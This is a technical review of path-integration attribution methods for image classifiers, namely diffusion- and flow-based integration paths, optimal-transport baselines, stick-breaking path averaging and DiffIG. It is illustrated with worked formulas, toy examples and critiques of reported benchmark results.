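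The two routes differ greatly in the extreme case where the training pictures are themselves pure Gaussian noise with variance 1. Adding more noise with variance-preserving weights leaves their distribution unchanged, so an ideal deterministic sampler with very small steps would leave every picture as it is. The arc formula, applied to the identical starting and final pictures, would instead raise the contrast by 41 percent and then lower it again.

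The arc example proves that a schedule can redistribute credit, but it can't predict the attribution map from a trained model's run, because real photographs are not pure noise. *Geometric Regularity in Deterministic Sampling of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes deterministic trajectories that all have almost the same shape, each within a low-dimensional subspace. The current estimate of the clean image sets the direction of travel, and that estimate changes during the run.

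### The weights in DDPath

Kavak and Wachinger report that DDPath weights the diffusion model's prediction by $1 - t/T$ and the classifier's correction by $t/T$. These weights sum to 1, as they would in a blend of two images, but the correction is an adjustment to the prediction. Suppose the predicted value of a pixel is 0.8 and the correction is 0.05. Standard guidance would give a mean of 0.85. At $t/T = 0.9$, DDPath's rule gives $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.125$, which is close to mid-gray (0). Unless the corrections are large, increasing $t$ mostly fades the image toward gray.

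The rule multiplies $\Sigma_\theta(x)$ by $t/T$ in the correction to the mean, where this factor scales the classifier's gradient. The variance of the sample stays at the predicted value $\Sigma_\theta(x)$, without the factor.

The weights in this rule don't produce the gradual reduction of noise that *Denoising Diffusion Path* describes. The noise can shrink only if the predicted variance depends on the step number, as it does in a standard sampler, although the notation $\Sigma_\theta(x)$ doesn't show this. In the 1,000-step model of Ho and colleagues, the variance of a single step falls from 0.02 to 0.0001 during denoising, so the standard deviation falls from about 0.14 to 0.01. If DDPath used those values, its waypoints would look more like grainy, faded photographs than like pure noise. A sampler with fewer, larger steps would add more noise at each step.

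Lei and colleagues tested the weights by setting a scaling parameter $a$ to 0.5, 1 and 2 and showing the resulting DDPath-IG maps for four photographs. They also reversed the scaling scheme, which gave more dispersed and noisier maps than the default. Both comparisons are visual, so they don't establish that the default weights produce more faithful maps.

Reversing the weights visibly changes the map, which suggests that something else varies with the step number, and the predicted variance is a likely candidate. If the diffusion model's predictions were the same at every step, reversing the weights would produce roughly the same waypoints in the opposite order. The map should then barely change, because a plain average of gradients ignores order. Other explanations are possible, since the paper's alternative accumulation formula contains the factor $t/T$, and random sampling can also make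 individual maps differ.

The effect of $a$ is harder to interpret. If it is an exponent on $t/T$, the correction's weight halfway through would be 0.71, 0.5 or 0.25 for the three settings. The mean would then fade through much the same pictures at a different pace. Apart from the effects of the noise and the steering, the change of pace would have fairly little effect on an exact integral, but it would directly change the printed average. Numerical scores for both accumulation rules would show whether $a$ improves the path or just moves the waypoints to a more favorable part of it.

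### Controlling the noise without a denoiser

A method can also set the mean and variance directly. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, do this in a method called Reveal-IG. At each stage it considers a whole distribution of noisy images and attributes changes in the classifier's average output,

$$G(\mu,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(\mu + \sigma\epsilon)].$$

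The path starts at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, in units where ImageNet's colors have mean 0 and variance 1. It ends at $\mu = x$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, so the final images are the photograph with moderate noise. Each pixel's score has one term for the change in its mean and another for the change in its variance:

$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial \mu_i}\,\mu_i'(t)\,dt \;+\; \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial \sigma_i}\,\sigma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

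For a single pixel with $f(x) = x^2$ and an input of 1, the average output along the path is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. Moving the mean from 0 to 1 contributes 1, and reducing the variance from 1 to 0.0625 contributes −0.9375. The score is therefore 0.0625, which equals the change in the average output from 1 to 1.0625. IG from zero would give 1. The difference is large because the average output for pure noise is 1, whereas $f(0) = 0$.

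Completeness holds only for this average output. The scores sum to $\mathbb{E}f(x + 0.25\epsilon) - \mathbb{E}f(\epsilon)$, not to a difference involving $f(x)$. Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge this limitation.

They distinguish Reveal-IG from methods that average attributions over sampled paths. For Gaussian noise, however, the two descriptions give the same scores. Fix one noise image $\epsilon$ and let $z(t) = \mu(t) + \sigma(t)\epsilon$. Differentiating the average output gives

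$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(z(t))\,\frac{dz_i}{dt}\,dt\right],$$

which is ordinary path attribution averaged over noise images. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ both change at constant rates, each path is a straight line from the noise to the photograph plus a quarter of the same noise. If the logarithm of the variance changes at a constant rate instead, the paths bend. As with the arc, the route depends on how the mean and the noise level change relative to each other.

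Murphy and Shrestha evaluated Reveal-IG on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their insertion and deletion tests use the same blurred fill, and they rank pixels either by the size of the score or by positive scores only. A third measure, Sensitivity-n, is a close relative of faithfulness correlation. The results for ResNet-50, where higher is better throughout, include three settings of the final noise level:

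| Method | Insertion minus deletion, by size | Insertion minus deletion, positive scores | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG from the mean color | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.020 |
| Guided IG | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.036 |
| Blur IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| Reveal-IG, final $\sigma = 1/256$ | 0.104 | 0.124 | 0.035 |
| Reveal-IG, final $\sigma = 0.25$ | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.080 |
| Reveal-IG, final $\sigma = 1$ | 0.170 | 0.177 | 0.054 |

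The default setting, 0.25, does best on the measures that use the sign of the scores. On a vision transformer, it also beats Blur IG in the ranking by size, 0.377 to 0.366.

The other two settings help explain the gain. When the final $\sigma$ is 1, the noise level stays constant and only the mean changes. The method is then IG from the mean color, applied to a smoothed classifier that averages the original classifier's output over noisy copies of each image. This alone more than doubles IG's score on all three measures. When the final $\sigma$ is $1/256$, the path removes almost all the noise, and the scores are lower. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from smoothing the classifier's response, including near the photograph, although removing part of the noise helps further.

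A fair comparison would also need more controls. Reveal-IG computes 500 gradients per image (10 noise samples at each of 50 steps) and takes about 1.1 seconds, while IG computes 50 and takes 0.165 seconds. The comparison includes Expected Gradients, which averages over real photographs as baselines, but not straight-line IG averaged over Gaussian noise. Adding that control would help separate the benefit of Reveal-IG's schedule from the benefit of averaging over noise.

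Murphy and Shrestha also plot where along the path each method accumulates its attribution, averaged over 100 photographs. IG accumulates most of it early and Reveal-IG most of it late. They prefer late accumulation because the later images contain more information about the photograph. But the plot depends on the pace at which the path is followed. If IG's path were followed at the pace $u^{3.3}$, its first tenth would fill the first half of the plot, and the attribution map would stay the same.

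Their two-dimensional experiment avoids that problem. They moved a small bump in the function's output around a circle centered on the baseline and recorded the attribution at a fixed point. Although the bump always stayed far from that point, IG's scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the chord. Reveal-IG's scores also changed, but less, because its early stages average over a wide area.

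Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2024) had already used noise to vary integration paths for language models. Their paper, *Improving LLM Attributions with Randomized Path-Integration*, applies path attribution to a model's attention scores, the internal weights that control how much each word draws on the others. They sample a baseline from a Gaussian diffusion process and integrate from there to the model's actual attention scores. Repeating this with different baselines gives several candidate attribution maps.

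The method then selects the candidate that scores best on the chosen metric. Barkan and colleagues report that it outperformed existing methods across five language models, four datasets and five metrics. These results are hard to interpret because choosing the best of several random maps raises the score on that metric even if the randomness has no other benefit. With ten independent candidates whose scores follow a bell curve, the best one averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A fair control would give the competing methods the same number of random candidates and the same selection rule, or score the selected map on a different metric.

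## Deterministic paths: running the generator backwards from the input

DDPath samples its waypoints, so it can't guarantee that the last one is the photograph. Inverting a deterministic generator avoids this problem because the run starts at the photograph and ends at a noise image. The noise image serves as the baseline, and the images in between serve as waypoints. Zhang and colleagues built a method on this idea and added a theory of which path to choose. Their code is named OTFlowSHAP.

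### From a photograph to its own noise image

A flow model is a network that assigns a velocity $v$ to every image at every moment. An image then moves according to the differential equation

$$\frac{d\gamma}{du} = v(\gamma(u),\,u), \qquad \gamma(1) = x,$$

where $u=0$ is the noise end and $u=1$ the photograph. If $v$ is smooth enough, the value at $u=1$ determines the whole trajectory, so solving backwards gives a single baseline $x' = \gamma(0)$. The DDIM sampler follows an equation of the same kind once the images are rescaled, so an ordinary diffusion model can also supply the path.

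The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues has four steps:

1. Solve the equation backwards from $x$ to find the baseline $x'$.
2. Solve it forwards from $x'$ and store the images at $K+1$ evenly spaced moments.
3. Replace the last stored image with $x$ itself.
4. Multiply the classifier's gradient at each waypoint by the displacement to the next one, and add up the products.

The third step is necessary because running a numerical solver backward and then forward doesn't return exactly to the starting value. Take a single pixel with velocity $v = \gamma$ and a starting value of 1. With $K$ simple steps, the backward pass multiplies the value by $1 - 1/K$ each time and the forward pass by $1 + 1/K$. The pixel ends at 0.904 with 10 steps each way and at 0.990 with 100. The difference between the starting and final values is called reconstruction drift.

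As with DDPath, fixing the last waypoint corrects the total but puts the leftover error into the last displacement. In the DDIM inversion tests by Song and colleagues, the typical error after 100 steps was about 3 percent of the brightness range. When 100 steps turn noise into a photograph, the average step changes a pixel by roughly half a percent of that range, so the corrective displacement could be several times longer than an average step. Zhang and colleagues use a more accurate solver, which should reduce the error. Storing the images during the backward pass would avoid the round trip.

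Kavak and Wachinger have a further reason to fix the endpoint. Their generators work at 256 by 256 pixels and their classifiers at 224 by 224, so they enlarge the photograph, invert it and shrink the waypoints. They also clamp the values to the range −1 to 1, and nearly a third of the values drawn from a standard Gaussian fall outside that range. The classifier therefore receives a somewhat altered version of the noise image produced by the inversion.

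Inversion takes more compute than a chord, mainly because it runs the generator. Kavak and Wachinger needed 200 network evaluations per photograph for PixelDiT, a flow model that works directly on pixels, and 100 for a diffusion model with DDIM. A chord between two given images needs no generator evaluations, but both kinds of path need about the same number of classifier gradients. The classifier doesn't influence the waypoints, so one can reuse them for every class, and linearity holds. The path can still double back, so Sensitivity(a) can fail.

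Finite steps also cause an error in the sum of gradients. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if $M$ bounds the second derivatives of $f$ and no step is longer than $V/K$, then

$$\Big|\sum_i \Phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x')\big)\Big| \le \frac{M V^2}{2K}.$$

Doubling the number of steps halves this bound, whereas more steps make the error worse on a path with fresh noise at every waypoint. They measured the gap on small bird photographs:

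| Steps | Average gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.483 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 0.895 | 11.7% |
| 50 | 0.411 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 0.229 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 0.101 | 1.3% |

Taking the gradient in the middle of each step makes the gap shrink faster. On a sum of ten sine functions, where the correct scores are known, the error fell with the square of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it. But a small gap doesn't show that the inversion was accurate. If the backward pass ends at a slightly wrong noise image, the scores still add up correctly for that image.

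### Why the path determines the formula

Zhang and colleagues separate two decisions: which path to take, and how to divide the change in output among the pixels along it. Their uniqueness theorem settles the second. It concerns the trace of pixel $i$, its contribution at each moment:

$$h_i(u) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(u))\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{du}.$$

The theorem assumes completeness, linearity and independence from pace. It also assumes that a pixel's score depends continuously on its own trace and on nothing else, and that the score is zero if the trace is zero throughout. The technical condition on the available functions, called separability, is that whenever one function gives pixel $i$ a certain trace, another gives pixel $i$ the same trace and every other pixel a trace of zero.

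The proof is easiest to follow on $f = x_1x_2$ and the chord from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where the trace of $x_1$ is $u$. Consider

$$g = \tfrac18\,(3x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 - x_2^2).$$

Along the chord, the partial derivative of $g$ is $u$ with respect to $x_1$ and 0 with respect to $x_2$. So $x_2$ must score zero for $g$, and by completeness $x_1$ receives the whole change in $g$, which is $1/2$. Since $x_1$ has the same trace for $f$ as for $g$, it must also score $1/2$ for $f$. The same argument works for any pixel and any trace, and gives the score $\int_0^1 h_i\,du$, which is the usual path integral.

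This argument does not assume linearity or independence from pace, since both follow from the result. It relies mainly on the condition that a pixel's score depends only on that pixel's own trace. Zhang and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that a rule without it would use information other than the pixel's own contributions. Someone who prefers the Shapley–Shubik method would reject the condition, because that method averages over many routes.

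Separability can fail on a path that crosses itself, since any smooth function has the same gradient both times the path visits the crossing point. It holds on a chord if the class of functions is rich enough. The theorem also requires a smooth $f$ and a path that never stops. The experiments use ResNet-18 classifiers, whose ReLU units aren't smooth, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

### Choosing a path by least action

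For the first decision, Zhang and colleagues look at all photographs together. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of noise images and $p_1$ the distribution of photographs. A flow from $p_0$ to $p_1$ pairs every noise image with a photograph and carries one to the other. Its kinetic action is the average squared speed,

$$\mathcal{A} = \mathbb{E}\int_0^1 \big\|v(\gamma(u),u)\big\|^2\,du,$$

and they choose the flow with the smallest action. By a theorem of Benamou and Brenier, the minimum equals $W^2$, the smallest average squared distance that any pairing of noise images with photographs can achieve. Finding that pairing is the quadratic optimal transport problem.

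Suppose images have one pixel, the noise values are 0 and 2, and the photographs have values 1 and 3. Pairing 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 gives an average squared distance of 1. Pairing 0 with 3 and 2 with 1 gives $(9+1)/2 = 5$. The first pairing is optimal, so the photograph with value 3 gets the baseline 2.

One advantage of this rule is that the path doesn't depend on the classifier. In Guided IG, the same gradients determine both the path and the scores, whereas here the generator determines the path and the classifier is used only to compute the scores. But the map then depends on the generator's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues warn that a generator trained on data with poor coverage or spurious correlations can produce misleading paths, and that the map may then reflect the generator's biases as well as the classifier's behavior.

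### Rectified Flow and Reflow

Nobody can compute the exact optimal flow for photographs, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it with Rectified Flow. Liu and Gong (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, train this model on pairs of a noise image $z'$ and a photograph $z$. Training draws a random moment $u$, mixes the pair, and asks the network to predict the velocity of the straight line between them:

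$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v\big((1-u)z' + u z,\;u\big) - (z - z')\big\|^2 .$$

The pairs are usually random at first, so many of the lines cross. In the one-pixel example, the lines from 0 to 3 and from 2 to 1 meet halfway, at 1.5, with velocities of 3 and −1. A network can return only one velocity for that image at that moment, and the average, 1, minimizes the squared error. The trained flow's trajectories can't cross, so they bend away from the training lines and connect different pairs. If each value stands for a narrow range of values, an accurate flow takes 0 to 1 and 2 to 3.

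Reflow runs the trained flow from many noise images, pairs each with the resulting picture, and trains a second network on these pairs. The lines between paired images now cross less often, so the new trajectories are straighter. Liu and Gong prove that this procedure never increases the average squared distance between the paired images. Zhang and colleagues call the first network 1-RF and the second 2-RF.

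The procedure may not reach the optimal pairing, though. Suppose both distributions are the same standard Gaussian in the plane, and a flow pairs each point with the point a quarter turn further around the center. No two points moving along the straight lines between pairs are ever in the same place at the same time, so a network can learn these paths with zero training loss, and Reflow leaves the pairing unchanged. The average squared distance between paired points is 4, but it would be 0 if every point stayed in place. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, notes that in general a training loss of zero doesn't imply optimal transport.

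Restricting the velocity field can rule out such rotations, but *On the Relation between Rectified Flows and Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the restricted procedure can still get stuck at a non-optimal pairing when the data fall into separate clusters, as they often do in applications. There is not even a general proof that the trajectories eventually become straight. *Limit Points of Reflow with Minibatch Optimal Transport* (2026) gives a counterexample to one natural argument that they do, but it is not known whether Reflow itself can produce such a case.

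Reflow comes close to optimal transport when the problem is easy. Zhang and colleagues tested it between two Gaussians in ten dimensions, where a formula gives the optimal flow. The action was 22 percent above the minimum for 1-RF and 0.2 percent above it for 2-RF. A third round didn't reduce it further. They don't claim to recover exact optimal transport on photographs.

They also prove that if the learned velocity field differs from the ideal one by at most $\varepsilon$, each score is off by at most $C\varepsilon$. The constant $C$ contains the factor $e^{L}$, where $L$ measures how sharply the velocity can change between nearby images. For $L = 10$ this factor is about 22,000, so the bound can be too loose to be useful.

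In experiments, attribution error grew roughly in proportion to field error across training checkpoints, with a median correlation above 0.95. But the errors were measured against the final checkpoint of a learned flow, not the optimal flow. The result therefore shows that the attribution maps stabilize as training converges, but not that they approach the maps the optimal flow would produce.

### Stability and deletion scores

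A practical worry is that retraining the generator could change the explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained flows from three random seeds and compared the resulting attribution maps:

| | 1-RF | 2-RF |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic action | 3,179 ± 296 | 3,007 ± 340 |
| Variance per pixel | 0.0032 | 0.0010 |
| Structural similarity of maps | 0.716 | 0.911 |
| Rank correlation of scores | 0.662 | 0.882 |

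Reflow made the maps much more consistent. With 1-RF, changing only the seed noticeably changes the pixel ranking, which is a serious drawback for an explanation of a fixed classifier.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. The action fell by only 5 percent, less than its spread, while the variance fell by more than two-thirds. If the three 2-RF models learned from the same generated pairs, that alone would tend to give them similar baselines. Stability is also a modest achievement, since IG from a black image has no seed and gives the same map every time.

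The main tests use CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ, a collection of 256 by 256 pixel portraits on which the classifier predicts gender. The table shows the area under the deletion curve with deleted pixels set to zero, where lower is better. Zhang and colleagues compute it from the raw class score rather than the probability. GradientSHAP, one of the methods compared, averages gradients at random points on lines from randomly chosen baselines to the input.

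| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 0.966 | 0.222 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.691 | 0.188 |
| IG | 0.670 | 0.188 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.525 | 0.216 |
| Rectified Flow path | 0.456 | 0.184 |
| DDIM path | 0.444 | 0.175 |

Both generated paths beat IG, but the standard deviations are about 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CelebA-HQ. The gap between the two generated paths on CIFAR-10 is much smaller, at 0.012, and only a paired test on the same photographs could show whether it is real. With a blurred fill, the flow path did best among the path methods on CIFAR-10 and the DDIM path did best on CelebA-HQ. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that their method is competitive on deletion. They used 1-RF for these tests, so the deletion scores don't show how the more stable 2-RF would perform.

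Zhang and colleagues report the flow path's largest advantage on Flow Consistency Error, which measures how far a path's velocity departs from the learned velocity field. On CIFAR-10 the error was 0.005 for the flow path, about 3,100 for the DDIM path and about 10,000 for IG. Since the flow path follows the learned field, a low error is almost guaranteed. They describe the measure as an internal check rather than a test of faithfulness. They also don't claim that the waypoints lie on the data manifold. The flow only has to end at the distribution of photographs, and its intermediate images are neither pure noise nor natural pictures.

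Both learned paths were nearly straight on CIFAR-10. The flow path was 2.3 percent longer than the straight line between its endpoints, so it could stray from that line by at most 11 percent of the line's length. The DDIM path was 5.9 percent longer than its own straight line.

### Exact optimal transport gives straight paths

If the flow were exactly optimal, the remaining bend would disappear. Kavak and Wachinger state this as a proposition, which follows from a classical result by McCann on optimal transport. Their breakdown of the kinetic energy shows why it holds. Write each path as a chord plus a deviation $\xi$, as before. Its velocity is then $(x - x') + \dot\xi$, where the dot means the rate of change. Squaring the velocity produces a cross term, whose integral is

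$$\int_0^1 \langle x - x',\,\dot\xi\rangle\,du = \langle x - x',\;\xi(1) - \xi(0)\rangle = 0,$$

because the deviation is zero at both ends. The average energy is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\|\dot\gamma\|^2du \;=\; \underbrace{W^2}_{\text{minimum}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|x-x'\|^2 - W^2}_{\text{pairing}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\|\dot\xi\|^2du}_{\text{deviation}} .$$

No term can be negative, so the energy reaches its minimum only if the pairing is optimal and the deviation is zero. Every photograph then travels along its chord at constant speed. A single velocity field can produce all these lines because optimally paired lines don't cross between their endpoints. Putting the constant velocity $x - x'$ into the path integral gives the IG formula.

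The ideal version of the method is thus IG from a specially paired noise baseline. Zhang and colleagues say so and regard the choice of baseline as the real contribution of transport. It is hard to credit the method's success to a curved path, because the path gets closer to the straight line between its endpoints as the approximation improves. Any benefit from the curve would have to come from the generator's errors.

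The paired baseline also depends on the input. Suppose a single pixel is normally distributed across photographs, with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5. The optimal pairing with standard Gaussian noise is $x = 0.2 + 0.5x'$, so a pixel of 0.7 gets the baseline 1 and a pixel of −0.3 gets −1. The baseline is just a shifted and rescaled copy of the input. In a real photograph, neighboring pixels are related and the paired image looks like noise, but the flow can still reconstruct the photograph from it. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a baseline without signal, and this one qualifies only if the classifier can't detect the information it contains about the photograph.

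The proposition assumes that both distributions are spread over the full space of pixel values. If photographs lie on a lower-dimensional surface, many noise images can pair with the same photograph. The paths are still straight, but the photograph no longer has a single baseline.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the remaining bend matters for their learned flow. On part of CIFAR-10, they compared the 1-RF path with the chord between the same two endpoints:

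| Test | IG from its usual baseline | Chord with the 1-RF endpoints | 1-RF path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.4179 | 0.4286 | 0.4303 |
| Deletion, black fill (lower is better) | 0.1825 | 0.1727 | 0.1795 |
| Deletion, blurred fill (lower is better) | 0.3866 | 0.3010 | 0.3134 |

The chord did better than the learned path on both deletion tests and achieved 86 percent of the learned path's gain on insertion. Most of the improvement over ordinary IG therefore comes from the new baseline. The comparison doesn't show that a photograph needs its own noise image. Kavak and Wachinger tested that separately by exchanging noise images between photographs.

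### Low action is not faithfulness

None of the three energy terms contains the classifier $f$, so two classifiers that rely on different parts of a photograph get the same least-action path. The action therefore can't be used to tell whether either attribution map is right.

A fall in action is also ambiguous, as Kavak and Wachinger point out. It can come from a better pairing, a straighter route or a more even pace, and a more even pace leaves the exact scores unchanged. The 5 percent fall in the Reflow experiment could come from any mixture of the three.

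Least action alone is a weak criterion for choosing a path, as two extreme cases show. If the reference distribution is a single black image, every input must be paired with that image, and straight paths have the least action. The optimal method is then IG from black, which the generated paths were supposed to improve on. If the reference distribution is the distribution of photographs itself, the least-action flow leaves every photograph unchanged, with zero action. The baseline then equals the input, so every pixel gets a score of zero.

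## DiffIG: a diffusion model that generates paths

DDPath and the inversion methods take their waypoints from a run that links one noise image to one photograph. *Diffusion Integrated Gradients* (DiffIG; Kim, Lee and Choi, 2026) instead trains a diffusion model on whole integration paths. Each denoising step turns a noisy path into a slightly cleaner one, and only the finished path supplies waypoints for the classifier. DiffIG builds its training paths using the procedure from Stick-Breaking Path Integration (SPI), an earlier method that needs no generator.

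### Stick-Breaking Path Integration

In *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution*, Jeon, Jeong and Choi (2023) consider any single path unreliable and average the maps from many. Their reasoning is based on the structure of a ReLU network, which divides the space of images into a vast number of regions and is linear within each one, so its gradient is constant inside a region and jumps at the border. A pixel's score is the sum of its gradients in the regions the path crosses, each multiplied by how much the pixel's value changes there. Two paths with the same endpoints can therefore give quite different maps, because they can cross mostly different regions.

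In SPI, each pixel moves from its baseline value to its final value on its own random timetable. For a path of $N$ steps, Kavak and Wachinger write the timetable of pixel $i$ as

$$(w_{i,1},\dots,w_{i,N}) \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}\Big(\frac{\alpha}{N},\dots,\frac{\alpha}{N}\Big), \qquad \lambda_{i,k} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{i,j}.$$

A Dirichlet draw is a random list of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, like the pieces of a broken stick. Here $w_{i,k}$ is the share of its journey that the pixel covers in step $k$, and $\lambda_{i,k}$ is the share it has covered so far. The waypoints and the final score are

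$$\gamma_{k,i} = x'_i + \lambda_{i,k}\,(x_i - x'_i), \qquad \mathrm{SPI}_i = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Phi_i\big(\gamma^{(m)}\big),$$

where $M$ is the number of random paths.

For $f = x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, three random paths of two steps each might look like this:

| Path | $x_1$ after step 1 | $x_2$ after step 1 | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
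| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Average | | | 0.52 | 0.48 |

If the variables are at $a$ and $b$ after the first step, $x_1$ scores $(1 + b - a)/2$, so the variable that moves later gets more credit. Averaged over many paths, both scores approach 1/2, which is also what IG gives. The attributions from each path satisfy completeness, so their average does too. Because every path is monotone, a pixel that equals its baseline still scores zero, as black pixels do when SPI starts from a black image.

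The concentration $\alpha$ controls how much the timetables differ. Halfway along the path, a pixel has made half its change on average, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{\alpha+1})$. This is 15 percentage points for $\alpha = 10$ and 1.6 for $\alpha = 1000$, at which point the paths nearly coincide with the chord. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, each pixel makes its whole change at one random moment. With fine enough steps, the pixels then change one at a time in random order, and the average is the Shapley–Shubik division.

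SPI can therefore give different attributions from IG, not just less noisy ones. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$, where IG and Shapley–Shubik disagree, changing $\alpha$ moves SPI's attributions from one to the other. In Jeon and colleagues' maps, a high $\alpha$ brought back the speckle seen with IG, while a low $\alpha$ gave cleaner objects but a checkered background. Their insertion and deletion scores were best at $\alpha = 10$.

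SPI was tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, with the standard fills for the insertion and deletion tests. FullGrad, one of the methods compared with SPI, adds the gradients of the network's internal bias terms to those of the pixels.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, Inception-v3 | Insertion, ResNet-18 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, Inception-v3 | Deletion, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
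| IG | 0.096 | 0.243 | 0.158 | 0.036 | 0.066 | 0.038 |
| Guided IG | 0.110 | 0.255 | 0.185 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.020 |
| FullGrad | 0.415 | 0.558 | 0.448 | 0.110 | 0.175 | 0.131 |
| SPI | 0.443 | 0.704 | 0.515 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.018 |

SPI came first in all six columns, with insertion scores three to five times those of IG. In a second test, Jeon and colleagues removed the top-ranked 10 percent of pixels from CIFAR-10 images and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell to 31.0 percent with SPI's ranking, 38.9 with Guided IG's and 39.7 with IG's. The shape of the removed regions can leak information to the retrained classifier, but the result is consistent with the first test.

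None of the competitors in the table averages over random draws. SmoothGrad does, and it had already improved IG considerably in tests by Kapishnikov and colleagues, but it is missing from the comparison. So while the results are good evidence that averaging helps, they only weakly support random timetables as the best thing to average over.

Jeon and colleagues also use the spread of a pixel's scores across paths. Their variant SPI-P fits a bell curve to those scores and reports the probability that the pixel exceeds a threshold set at the top 5 percent of the averaged map. Suppose two pixels both average 2, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. If the threshold is 1, the steadier pixel gets a probability of 0.98 and the erratic one 0.69. If the threshold is 3, the steadier pixel gets 0.02 and the erratic one 0.31. Consistency therefore raises a pixel's probability only when its average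 is above the threshold.

### Which distribution of paths?

On average, SPI spreads each pixel's moves evenly over time. Jeon and colleagues suggest using a bell curve instead, so that the path advances mostly early or mostly late. If the integral were exact, this would not change the attributions, because all the pixels would speed up and slow down together. To change how credit is divided, a method has to change the order in which parts of the image appear, for instance by moving the corgi's head before the grass.

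Changing each pixel on an independent schedule also produces unnatural intermediate images. With a black baseline and $\alpha = 10$, the halfway image is a dimmed photograph covered in grain, because neighboring pixels have moved different fractions of the way from black to their final values. DiffIG addresses both problems. It generates its paths in the latent space of an autoencoder, where one variable can affect many pixels together, and it lets the user steer which paths the generator produces.

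### How DiffIG generates a path

Kavak and Wachinger describe the components. The latent space comes from a pretrained β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an adjustable weight $\beta$ on keeping the latent codes close to a simple distribution. A path through this space is a list of codes, $\tau = (z_0, z_1, \dots, z_N)$. The diffusion model is a transformer for sequences that learns to remove noise from such lists:

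$$\tau_s = \sqrt{a_s}\;\tau + \sqrt{1-a_s}\;\epsilon .$$

This is the forward formula for images, with a path in place of the image. A code's position in the list measures progress from baseline to input, while the subscript $s$ counts noise steps. A partly denoised $\tau_s$ is a whole path with noise in every code, so DiffIG does not compute the classifier's gradients on it for the attribution.

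Two further networks, the guidance predictors, look at a noisy path and estimate how good the finished one will be. The first predicts faithfulness. Its training target is

$$J_{\text{faith}} = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{Conf}^{\text{ins}}(r) - \mathrm{Conf}^{\text{del}}(r)\big],$$

the classifier's confidence after inserting a share $r$ of the top-ranked pixels minus its confidence after deleting the same share, averaged over several shares. The second predictor has a weight called $\lambda_{\text{comp}}$ and probably concerns complexity, meaning how widely a map spreads its credit. The project's code includes complexity measures, as leekwoon notes in *DiffIG GIG Backup*.

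The method then works as follows:

1. Draw a list of pure noise as long as a path.
2. Denoise it with the random DDPM sampler, and at each step push the whole list in the direction that raises the predicted rewards.
3. Turn the finished path into images and accumulate the classifier's gradients along it.
4. Repeat with new noise and average the maps.

The push follows the pattern of classifier guidance, with the predicted rewards in place of the classifier's log-probability, so the guided mean has the form

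$$\mu + \Sigma\,\nabla\big[\lambda_{\text{faith}}\,J_{\text{faith}}(\tau_s) + \lambda_{\text{comp}}\,J_{\text{comp}}(\tau_s)\big].$$

The predictors are trained on noisy paths, so their gradients are usable throughout the run. DDPath lacks this safeguard if the classifier that guides it was trained only on clean photographs.

MA-GIG, the latent-space method of Kim and colleagues, needs no network that has learned anything about paths. DiffIG needs a good deal of preparation:

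| Component | What it learns | Retrained for each classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | The latent codes | No |
| Path diffusion model | The distribution of stick-breaking paths | No |
| Faithfulness predictor | Insertion minus deletion | Yes |
| Second predictor | Probably complexity | Yes |

Each combination of dataset and classifier needs its own two predictors, so the six combinations in the DiffIG ablations required twelve. Anyone who fine-tunes the classifier would have to retrain both predictors or accept guidance meant for the old classifier.

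The guidance also weakens the method's axiomatic guarantees. Completeness requires fixed endpoints and the displacements, as it does for DDPath. Linearity fails, as in Guided IG, because the path depends on the classifier. Implementation invariance may also fail, because two training runs of the same predictor can steer the sampler differently. Neither of these last two problems arises when both guidance weights are zero, because the generator then does not use the classifier.

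### Results

Kim and colleagues report that DiffIG matches or outperforms existing path-based methods. Their main measure is DiffID, the insertion area minus the deletion area, which is unrelated to DiffIG despite the similar name. A benchmark listing of their results shows 0.637 on the validation set of Oxford-IIIT Pet, which covers 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and 0.430 on 500 photographs from Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. A separate entry lists 0.571 for the Oxford-IIIT Pet test set.

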